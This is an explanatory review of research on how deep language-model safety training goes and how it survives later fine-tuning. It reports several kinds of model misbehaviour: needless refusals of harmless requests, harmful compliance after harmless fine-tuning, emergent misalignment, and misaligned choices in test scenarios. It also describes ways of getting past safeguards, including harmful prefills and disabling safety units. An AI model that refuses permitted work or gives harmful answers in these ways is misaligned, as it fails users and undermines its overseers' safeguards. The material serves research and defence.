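A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on most safety tests. Researchers therefore also use XSTest, a set of harmless requests that share words with harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 of these, and their model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half with needless refusals or warnings. They suspect the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind.

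Wang and colleagues had the same problem and tested that remedy. Two models trained on STAR-1 answered only 68.9% of the harmless requests on average. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite STAR-1's harmful requests as similar but harmless ones, and added up to 915 of these, with helpful answers, to the training data. The models then answered 78.1% of the harmless requests, but their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

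The training method also affects this balance. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models in three ways. The first was plain fine-tuning on 16,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 safety examples. In the second, the safety examples included reasoning about whether the request was harmful. The third, ORPO, used pairs of a better and a worse response to the same request. Each table cell gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, in that order. WildJailbreak consists of disguised harmful requests, and StrongREJECT includes both direct and disguised ones.

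| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 / 59.1 / 51.2% | 65.5 / 72.1 / 33.3% | 6.0 / 0.4 / 17.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.8 / 44.2 / 35.3% | 34.3 / 31.0 / 7.4% | 59.6 / 36.0 / 62.4% |
| With reasoning | 45.3 / 38.6 / 36.6% | 6.7 / 7.9 / 4.3% | 42.8 / 0.8 / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 3.4 / 18.8% | 1.2 / 0.0 / 3.8% | 34.4 / 31.6 / 32.0% |

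After plain fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen refused about 60% of the harmless requests but still gave harmful answers to 48% and 35% of the disguised harmful ones. They may have learned to react to alarming words more than to harm. Adding reasoning reduced the needless refusals in all three models, to almost zero in Gemma, but barely helped with WildJailbreak. Models trained with ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers, but part of that lead may be due to their different training data (11,179 prompts with paired responses). The refusal figures are approximate because the researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases.

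### Measuring depth token by token

These tests show whether a model refuses, but they do not show how far the training changed it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared tuned models with their base models at each position in a response. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For request x and response y, the divergence at position k is

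`KL_k = sum over tokens v of p_tuned(v | x, y_before_k) × log [p_tuned(v | x, y_before_k) / p_base(v | x, y_before_k)]`

The divergence is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose, to simplify, that only two tokens are possible. At the first position, the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.8), or about 1.34. If the tuned model gives 0.55 and 0.45 at a later position, and the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is only 0.005.

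Lin and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning changes ordinary answers most at the start. Qi and colleagues studied harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, to which a safe model should assign low probability throughout. They compared the next-token predictions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and the tuned version of Gemma-7B with those of their base models. In both cases, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the tuned model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

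Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Such a model can look safe in ordinary tests because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

`p(harmful answer) = p(first token) × p(the rest, given the first token)`

If training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. The model will almost never produce it unaided, even though training has barely affected most of the answer. People can circumvent safety training that is this shallow.

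Base models also give far fewer harmful responses when their responses begin with a refusal. Llama-2-7B, with no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its response with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. After pretraining, both models already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could get most of its effect by making a refusal's first words more likely.

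### Why the change stays near the start

Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to begin with a refusal. People do not write answers that start to help with a crime and then stop, so the fine-tuning data contain no examples of recovering from a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses. Qi and colleagues argue that once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, the model rarely produces a harmful opening and so receives almost no penalty for what would follow one.

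Lyu, Cai and colleagues add an explanation based on the training loss in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). When a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. A refusal's first word may be improbable for a base model, so training pushes it up strongly. Later words follow naturally from the opening, so training pushes them up less. They prove that the learning signal nearly vanishes at late positions if the base model is almost certain of each token.

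Real models are less certain than that. In measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next refusal token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, which still leaves a push about half as strong as the maximum. The argument therefore explains why training favours the opening of a refusal, but not why later positions would barely change.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a broader explanation. Early tokens form part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive training signals from many positions, while signals from late tokens become diluted. The paper applies this explanation to both supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some newer methods produce large changes well after the first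 tokens.

### Teaching a model to recover

If ordinary data contain no examples of recovery, a developer can add some. Qi and colleagues put together 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In half of the training cases, the model learned to refuse straight away. In the other half, the context already included the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100, and the model learned to continue with the refusal. To preserve its other abilities, they also trained it on ordinary Alpaca requests a, with responses b that the model itself had written before this training:

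`loss = 0.2 × mean of [−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × mean of [−log p(b | a)]`

The resulting text switches incoherently from a partial harmful answer to a refusal, so neither human writers nor the model would be likely to produce it.

This training raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's divergence from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. When a response had already begun harmfully, the original model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. On the same requests, the success rates of two other kinds of attack, which the added examples did not imitate, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, which could be due to chance.

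These results are good evidence that shallowness comes from the training data and that a few hundred examples can reduce it. They do not show how deep the new behaviour goes, because the model was tested on recovering from only the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, after training on up to 100. AlpacaEval also does not test whether the model now refuses more harmless requests. *Beyond Surface Alignment: Rebuilding LLMs Safety Mechanism* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the remedy as less effective against attacks it was not designed for, which fits the smaller improvements on the other two. The paper reports that its own method for deepening refusal cut the success of six kinds of attack by about 95% across four model families.

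A model may also recognise harm late in a response without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn are repeated partway through a response, the model's internal states at those tokens clearly separate harmful from harmless text. Repeating the tokens also leads the model to reconsider and often refuse, without retraining. The effect appeared in several model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A model with shallow safety training may therefore be able to detect harm deep in a response but not routinely check for it.

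### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, adapted the LIMA hypothesis to safety. They propose that safety training teaches two things to a model that can already carry out harmful requests: whether to comply or refuse, and a small set of standard refusals.

The narrower claim is easier to test than the original one. An assistant that fails at mathematics may lack knowledge or merely present its reasoning badly, whereas one that helps with a harmful request evidently has the knowledge, so the researchers can concentrate on the decision to help or refuse. But the hypothesis covers only refusal, not the harder cases in which a safe response needs judgment, such as giving part of the requested information.

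Li and Kim first compared the hidden states of models with and without safety training. They gave each model a harmful request alone, then the same request followed by the beginning of a refusal or of a compliant answer. In every layer, the hidden states for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal in the safety-trained models, and closer to those for the compliant answer in the others. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient, since safety training may also make subtler changes.

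They then looked for the parts of each model that refusal depends on. About 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 1.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, seemed to matter for safety and hardly at all for other tasks. Disabling them raised the share of successful attacks from 18% to 84% in the Llama 2 model and from 29% to 93% in the Llama 3 model, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.3 and 3.6 points respectively. Keeping these units and some others fixed during later training reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it.

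Safety training may have changed more of the model than the small share of safety units. Disabling a few units can break a behaviour that also depends on many others. Li and Kim classified about 70% of the units in the Llama 2 model as serving both safety and other tasks. When that model had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), disabling the safety units raised the attack success rate only from 3% to 19%, so much of its ability to refuse must have remained elsewhere. Li and Kim conclude that safety relies on these units, not that they make up all of it.

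The hypothesis also takes some care to reconcile with the token measurements. Li and Kim expected a safety-trained model to lean towards refusal at every step, but Qi and colleagues found that its predictions deep in a harmful answer were close to the base model's. Li and Kim accept that current training keeps the model on the right direction for only a limited number of tokens. They suggest that "superficial" might no longer describe a model that could reconsider its decision at each step.

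### Do newer methods go deeper?

Several methods from 2026 make the model assess a request in writing before it responds. *ShallowDefend* (2026) repeated the divergence measurement on such a model. The difference from the untrained version was spread across the written assessment, peaked near the decision and then gradually disappeared. The training had clearly affected more than the first few tokens, but the two models behaved alike again after the decision, and the reply's safety still depended on it. The method seems to have moved the critical point to a better place, after some reasoning, more than it spread safety through the whole response.

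*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined a written assessment with reinforcement learning. After brief fine-tuning on safety reasoning, training rewarded the model separately for assessing the request, avoiding harmful content, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful advice. When a safety update would have reduced reasoning ability, the method removed the conflicting part. On safety data, the divergence stayed high well beyond the first tokens. The paper also reports better safety and fewer needless refusals than earlier methods in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

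High divergence over many tokens shows how far a change in the model's predictions extends, but only a test of behaviour can show whether the change helps. Any training that teaches a model to write several paragraphs about safety will change its predictions throughout those paragraphs, even if the model would fail to recover from a wrong decision. Qi and colleagues reported both divergence and behaviour for the same model, which strengthens their evidence for deeper training.

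Nguyen and colleagues studied depth in another sense, across the layers of the network. At each layer, they calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. After plain fine-tuning or ORPO, the difference peaked in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network. This suggests that reasoning data spread refusal over more layers, but they also found that a single component in layer 31 had by far the largest effect on refusal in the Llama model trained with reasoning. None of the three methods produced refusal that was spread out, separate from general ability and easy to correct with small edits.

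Other researchers have moved safety training into pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text, and used the same format in post-training. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model and one with ordinary post-training both refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but theirs resisted attacks better. The ordinary model had no verdicts in either stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

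To isolate the effect of timing, Minder and colleagues pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and added short comments, written from the viewpoint of an assistant with stated values, to about a tenth of the documents. Some models saw the comments throughout pretraining, others only near the end, and all had the same post-training. Models that saw the comments only near the end resisted attacks at least as well as those that saw them throughout. But only the models that saw them throughout changed their choices in moral dilemmas unlike their training data, ranking truthfulness and justice highest.

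The advantage of early comments in avoiding risky choices grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. It shrank when the post-training responses did not match the values in the comments. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training had little effect on the models' values, even far beyond the roughly 5% where the other gains levelled off. The models are still small, and the researchers measured values by the probabilities the models gave to two fixed options, not by how the models behaved in practice.

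## Does the learned behaviour survive further training?

Many assistant models are trained further, either by developers who add later stages or by customers who fine-tune them on their own examples. Even harmless data can weaken what a model learned earlier. A few hundred updates on ordinary instructions can make it comply with harmful requests or answer without reasoning first. In several experiments, a little more training restored the earlier behaviour.

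### Refusals after harmless training

Training meant to remove safeguards can do so with little data, but refusals can also weaken by accident. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured this in eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets: the instruction sets Alpaca, Dolly and Code Alpaca, and the problem sets GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions). They used LoRA with 1,600 examples per run and repeated each run with three random seeds. They also trained all the parameters of two models on the instruction sets. The table shows how often some of the models complied with 288 harmful requests, as judged by another language model.

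| Model | Before | After instruction data | After GSM8K or MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all parameters trained | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | Not run |
| Qwen3-8B, all parameters trained | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% | Not run |

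The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Across the main experiment's seven models, Alpaca raised compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code Alpaca in 15. MedQA never did, and GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B. One likely reason is that instruction datasets train a model to start answering almost any request immediately. This probably conflicts with refusal training, which has its largest effect on the same opening tokens. A maths problem looks much less like a harmful request. Runs that were identical except for the random seed differed by up to 26 points, so a developer has to test each fine-tuned model, even after an otherwise identical run turned out safe.

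Cao and colleagues also asked whether the tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they trained simple classifiers to separate the two kinds of request using its internal states. They then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to the tuned versions and measured the separation:

`d' = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation`

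At the last token of the request, all 138 tuned models kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including the one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points kept a median of 38% of the separation, while the others kept 87%. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation of −0.87).

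The training thus seems to have damaged the link between detecting harm and refusing, but not the detection itself. Part of the change is unrelated to safety. When the researchers repeated the test for the length of requests instead of their harmfulness, the separation before the answer also fell, to 58% and 72% in the two groups. A classifier also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

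In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance rose by a median of 22 points, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 updates (200 examples).

### Reasoning that disappears

Reasoning models can stop producing reasoning traces when they are fine-tuned on examples that lack them. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The training responses gave an explanation and an answer but no separate reasoning trace. After three epochs, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B no longer produced any complete traces on new chemistry questions, yet their accuracy had risen to between 50% and 57%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the loss.

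The loss also spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B produced a valid trace for 60% of the problems and answered 80% of all problems correctly. Its accuracy was 98% when it produced a valid trace, which implies about 53% on the rest. This gap suggests that the model could still reason well but did so less often, although some of the gap may exist because the model skipped its reasoning on harder problems.

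A developer can represent missing reasoning with an empty reasoning block or leave the block out, and this small formatting choice had a large effect. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces kept 71% of its valid traces in chemistry with an empty block, but none when the block was left out. Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K without the block, so neither format is safe for every model. On GSM8K, the default format was not the more protective one for three of the four models.

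Further training can harm a model even when the data was written to train assistants. Sheikh (*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 8,544 instructions and responses written by people, and the model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 69.6% to 25.3%. Instruction following can also decline, as Baseten found when it repeatedly trained models on customers' tasks.

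### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation for such losses in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used far more data. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts a dataset, the fewer bits it needs to encode it. Suppose that one model has to compress a pretraining dataset D1 and a much smaller alignment dataset D2. The best probabilities for the combined data are an average weighted by size:

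`p = (|D1| × p1 + |D2| × p2) / (|D1| + |D2|)`

If D1 is 1,000 times as large as D2, it determines nearly all of the average. Now add a small third dataset, D3, which stands for later fine-tuning. The model has to compress the first two a little less well to make room for it. The total cost is lowest if most of the loss falls on the smaller dataset. Ji and colleagues prove that, as D3 grows, compression of the two datasets worsens at rates related by

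`rate for D2 ≈ k × rate for D1, where k = |D1| / |D2|`

up to a constant factor. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the softer spring stretches further:

`F ∝ |D_i| × change in KL(model, D_i)`

The size of a dataset corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in KL divergence corresponds to how far the spring stretches. If k is 1,000, a disturbance that increased the model's divergence from its pretraining data by 0.001 would increase its divergence from its alignment data by about 1.

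These magnitudes should not be taken literally, because the proof describes a model that learns from all three datasets together. Developers train on them one after another, which gives the latest data far more influence than its size would suggest. If influence depended only on size, LIMA's thousand examples would hardly have affected a model pretrained on over a trillion tokens. The formula also describes later training only by its size, so it cannot explain why 1,600 Alpaca examples weakened refusals in every model and 1,600 MedQA examples in none.

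The experiments support a weaker claim, that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. The loss was lower for the later versions trained on earlier outputs in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). It may also have been lower because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

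In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started out producing more positive text, but their positivity fell faster and ended lower. Their higher starting point cannot explain the lower endpoint, so this is better evidence for a rebound. The early drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory predicts.

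### Decay and rebound in a training step

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from what a single training step does. They define a score S, the probability that a model's response is aligned, which can mean safe, positive or whatever else the training aimed for. In the simplest case, every response is a single token and training on one token does not directly affect the scores of others. With a learning rate of η, one step changes S by

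`ΔS = η × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)`

`driving force = sum over i of (a_i − b_i) × p_i`

`rebound force = (1 − S) × sum over i of b_i² − S × sum over i of a_i²`

Here a_i is the probability of response i among the model's aligned responses, b_i is its probability among the model's other responses, and p_i is its share of the new training data. The driving force is positive if the new data resemble the aligned responses more than the others.

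The rebound force comes from how training changes the scores of responses. Each step raises a response's score in proportion to its share of the data and lowers it in proportion to the probability the model already gives that response. The two effects cancel when the data match the model's own responses, but if the aligned responses are missing from the data, training only lowers their scores.

The squares make narrow habits decay faster. Suppose that a model gives an aligned response 90% of the time, that its other responses are spread evenly over ten options, and that the new data favour neither kind. If the aligned response is always the same sentence, the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89. If the model instead chooses evenly among ten aligned sentences, the force is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08. The one-sentence habit therefore starts to decay about eleven times as fast as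 the ten-sentence one.

Huang and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They taught the models refusal with four datasets, which ranged from one fixed template to responses in many styles, and then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca. Models trained on narrower data reached lower safety scores, and they lost safety faster than models that started from the same score but were trained on more varied data. The researchers could not measure the two forces in models of this size, so the result fits the theory but does not confirm the mechanism.

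It also complicates the advice to use responses in one consistent style. Consistency seems to help a model learn a behaviour, but too little variety may make that behaviour easier to lose in further training. LIMA's responses share a tone but vary in content, which is much less extreme than a fixed refusal, and nobody has tested whether this kind of consistency has the same effect.

The researchers also found that a behaviour can leave traces after it has disappeared. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the score was back where it started, and then repeated the first training. Models with more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster. Before the retraining, Gemma-2-2B still gave higher probabilities to the safety examples it had first learned, so the reversal had not simply returned it to its pretrained state. In one run, the average log-probability per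 token on these examples was −1.376 for the base model and −1.041 for a model that had trained on them for 1,024 steps before the reversal, which makes each token about 40% more probable on average.

### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Bad behaviour can be just as unstable. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a few thousand examples of code with security flaws made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Huang and colleagues trained three base models on data that produce this effect, then on harmless responses. The share of misaligned answers fell steeply within a few steps of the harmless training, however long the harmful training had lasted.

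The repair was less complete than the score suggested. When the models were trained on the harmful data again, the broad misalignment returned within a few steps, and it returned faster in models that had first trained on that data for longer. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a related study of models that process images, also found that models recovered only partly after harmless training. In one example, the misalignment score assigned by a judge fell from 95 to 55 as the model replaced an invented description of the image with a judgmental and stereotyped one.

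A few thousand examples of insecure code can change a model's conduct, and a few steps of further training can change it back. Alignment may therefore be shallow, in that training only selects among ways of behaving that the model learned in pretraining, though this evidence does not prove it. The insecure code also contains nothing about the other subjects on which the model starts to misbehave, which supports the same view.

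But the original hypothesis said that alignment teaches format and style, and a change in behaviour across unrelated subjects goes well beyond both. The faster relearning also shows that the model does not fully return to its earlier state. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that small datasets can have broad effects and that these effects are easy to reverse in the model's visible behaviour, but it is poor evidence that the underlying change was small.

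### What repetition costs later

A model trained many times on the same few solutions can look as good as any other until its next stage of training. Sheikh tested this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which could already solve 94.7% of the test problems when made to reason first. Sheikh used LoRA to train all three versions in the table for 140 updates on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, then continued training each version's adapter (the added weights) on data that did not teach mathematics. The two stress tests lasted only 20 updates but used three times the learning rate.

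| Training solutions | Before later training | One epoch of instructions | Stress test, instructions | Stress test, puzzles with bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, about eight times each, with a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

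The model in the last row saw the same few problems just as often but lost nothing, so the harm came from repeating the text of the solutions. The effect recurred in two further runs, in two other models and with traces from a stronger teacher, but its size was unpredictable. In the stress test with instructions, repeating solutions caused an extra loss of 12.6 to 61.1 points compared with showing each solution once.

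Sheikh's explanation is that LoRA's added weights are the product of two small matrices, U and V, so one update changes them by about

`UΔV + ΔUV`

An update of a given size moves the model further when U and V are larger. Repetition had made U about twice as large, and later updates moved the weights 1.6 times as far. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one, whose U begins at zero, should remove this difference. This protected the model during the epoch of instructions, leaving accuracy at 96.2%. In the stress test with instructions, accuracy still fell to 86.4%, compared with 95.1% for the model that saw each solution once, so large updates are only part of the explanation.

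Most of the lost ability came back quickly. After the stress test with instructions, five updates on new maths solutions recovered 98% of the loss. So did twenty updates on reasoning about other subjects, which contained almost no mathematics, so the model had mostly lost the habit of reasoning properly. Adding "Wait" to make it continue recovered only 41% of the loss, so stopping too soon was only part of the problem.

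This matters for small reasoning datasets such as s1 and LIMO because they rely on repetition. In Sheikh's experiments, one to three passes did little harm to the 9-billion-parameter model, but five passes, as many as s1 used, lowered its score by 9.5 points in the stress test with instructions. However, s1 and LIMO trained all the parameters, and Sheikh did not test full-parameter reasoning training. The model also started with almost no room to improve on the test, so the experiment cannot show whether a real gain from repetition would survive.

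Repetition mainly slowed learning when the model was trained on a skill it lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. The model trained repeatedly on fewer solutions reached 37.9%, while the one trained once on more solutions reached 66.3%.

Collecting several solutions to each problem seems a sensible precaution. It requires no new problems, and large open datasets such as OpenThoughts3 already have many responses to each question.

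### Replaying old data and limiting updates

The simplest way to protect a behaviour is to keep training on it. When Sheikh replayed the original solutions as 6.25% of each later batch, the extra loss from repetition fell from 13.1 points to 1.1 in a mild stage of 60 updates. Replay helped less under harsher training, where accuracy after the two stress tests was 91.5% and 55.8% with replay, compared with 59.3% and 22.5% without it. The theory of Huang and colleagues suggests that replay works because the old examples restore the probability that each training step takes away.

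Replay requires the original data, which customers often lack. They can instead limit what the new examples change. Twist and colleagues added an empty reasoning block to the chemistry examples but masked it from the loss, so the models were not trained to leave the block empty. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept many more of their reasoning traces in chemistry and nearly all of them in mathematics and code. However, Qwen3-8B learned less chemistry, peaking at 44% to 47% accuracy. The Llama model kept 62% of its chemistry traces with the masked block, compared with 71% with an ordinary empty block.

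Having GPT-5-mini write the missing traces cost more than masking the empty block, and the results were less predictable. Nearly all of the Llama model's traces stayed valid, but Olmo-3-7B produced valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems, compared with 69% under masking.

Training fewer parameters can reduce the loss of refusals but does not reliably prevent it. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, LoRA weakened refusals less than full fine-tuning did, but it still raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from under 1% to at least 34%. A more direct method is to penalise changes that move the model away from an earlier copy of the model. This protected old facts well in the work of Kaplan and colleagues, but whether it protects refusals equally well is an open question.

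### Putting alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also act before they release a model. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some of the post-training data into the pretraining data for models with 135 million or 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the smaller model on about 10 billion tokens, post-trained it on music texts or on FLAN's instructions, and then fine-tuned it on a different subject.

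In the main test, the models learned about music and then chemistry. Early exposure hardly changed the loss on music right after post-training, but after the chemistry stage, models with early exposure had a lower music loss than those without it. Two models that perform equally well on release can therefore differ in how well they keep what they learned. Early exposure also improved the trade-off between old and new learning when the post-training data were instructions.

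Part of the benefit could have come from training on the music data more often, so the researchers also held the total amount of music data fixed. Moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at first but better after the later fine-tuning. The researchers measured all these results by loss, which can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with values. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well. Each test scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% with them. On scenarios the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to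 6%.

The difference survived post-training on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training. After this, the two models chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues report that the effect also lasted through later harmless fine-tuning but did not prevent emergent misalignment. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the researchers trained each model only once.

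Developers may not need to include the synthetic documents from the start of pretraining. Adding a billion tokens at the end, half of them synthetic documents, left a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. A full run took about 20,000 H100 hours, while the late addition would take fewer than 40 if compute time is proportional to tokens. The late addition also lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 47%, whereas including the documents throughout lowered it to 45%.

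Timing seems to matter for refusals too, though the evidence is less clear. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They began adding refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. The paper's summary favours starting after 20% to 60%, but the results after fine-tuning on GSM8K favour 0% or 20%. GSM8K is also a mild test, since fine-tuning on it left refusals nearly intact in most of the models Cao and colleagues studied.

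*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that documents teach values more robustly than instruction examples do, but acknowledges that compute costs prevented a clean comparison. Minder and colleagues found that comments added throughout pretraining changed a model's moral choices more than comments added near the end. Late training may therefore be enough for only some behaviours.

The table compares the main remedies by what each requires and what it achieved. The results are not on a common scale because each study tested a different behaviour.

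| Remedy | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying old examples in 6.25% of each batch | Access to the old data | Extra loss of 1.1 points instead of 13.1 in a mild later stage |
| Merging the adapter and starting a new one | Very little | 96.2% accuracy instead of 86.0% after one epoch of instructions |
| Leaving empty reasoning out of the loss | Very little, but some models learn less of the new task | 62% valid chemistry traces in the Llama model, compared with none in its default format |
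| Aligned documents throughout pretraining | A new model, about 20,000 processor-hours | 9% misaligned choices instead of 34% after post-training |
| Aligned documents at the end of pretraining | Fewer than 40 processor-hours, by proportion | 15.2% misaligned choices, compared with 13.2% for documents throughout |

The first three remedies depend on whoever trains the model next, who may not know that anything needs protecting. Changes to pretraining help even if the next developer takes no precautions, but only the original developer can make them, and there is little evidence so far on how much further training their effects can survive.
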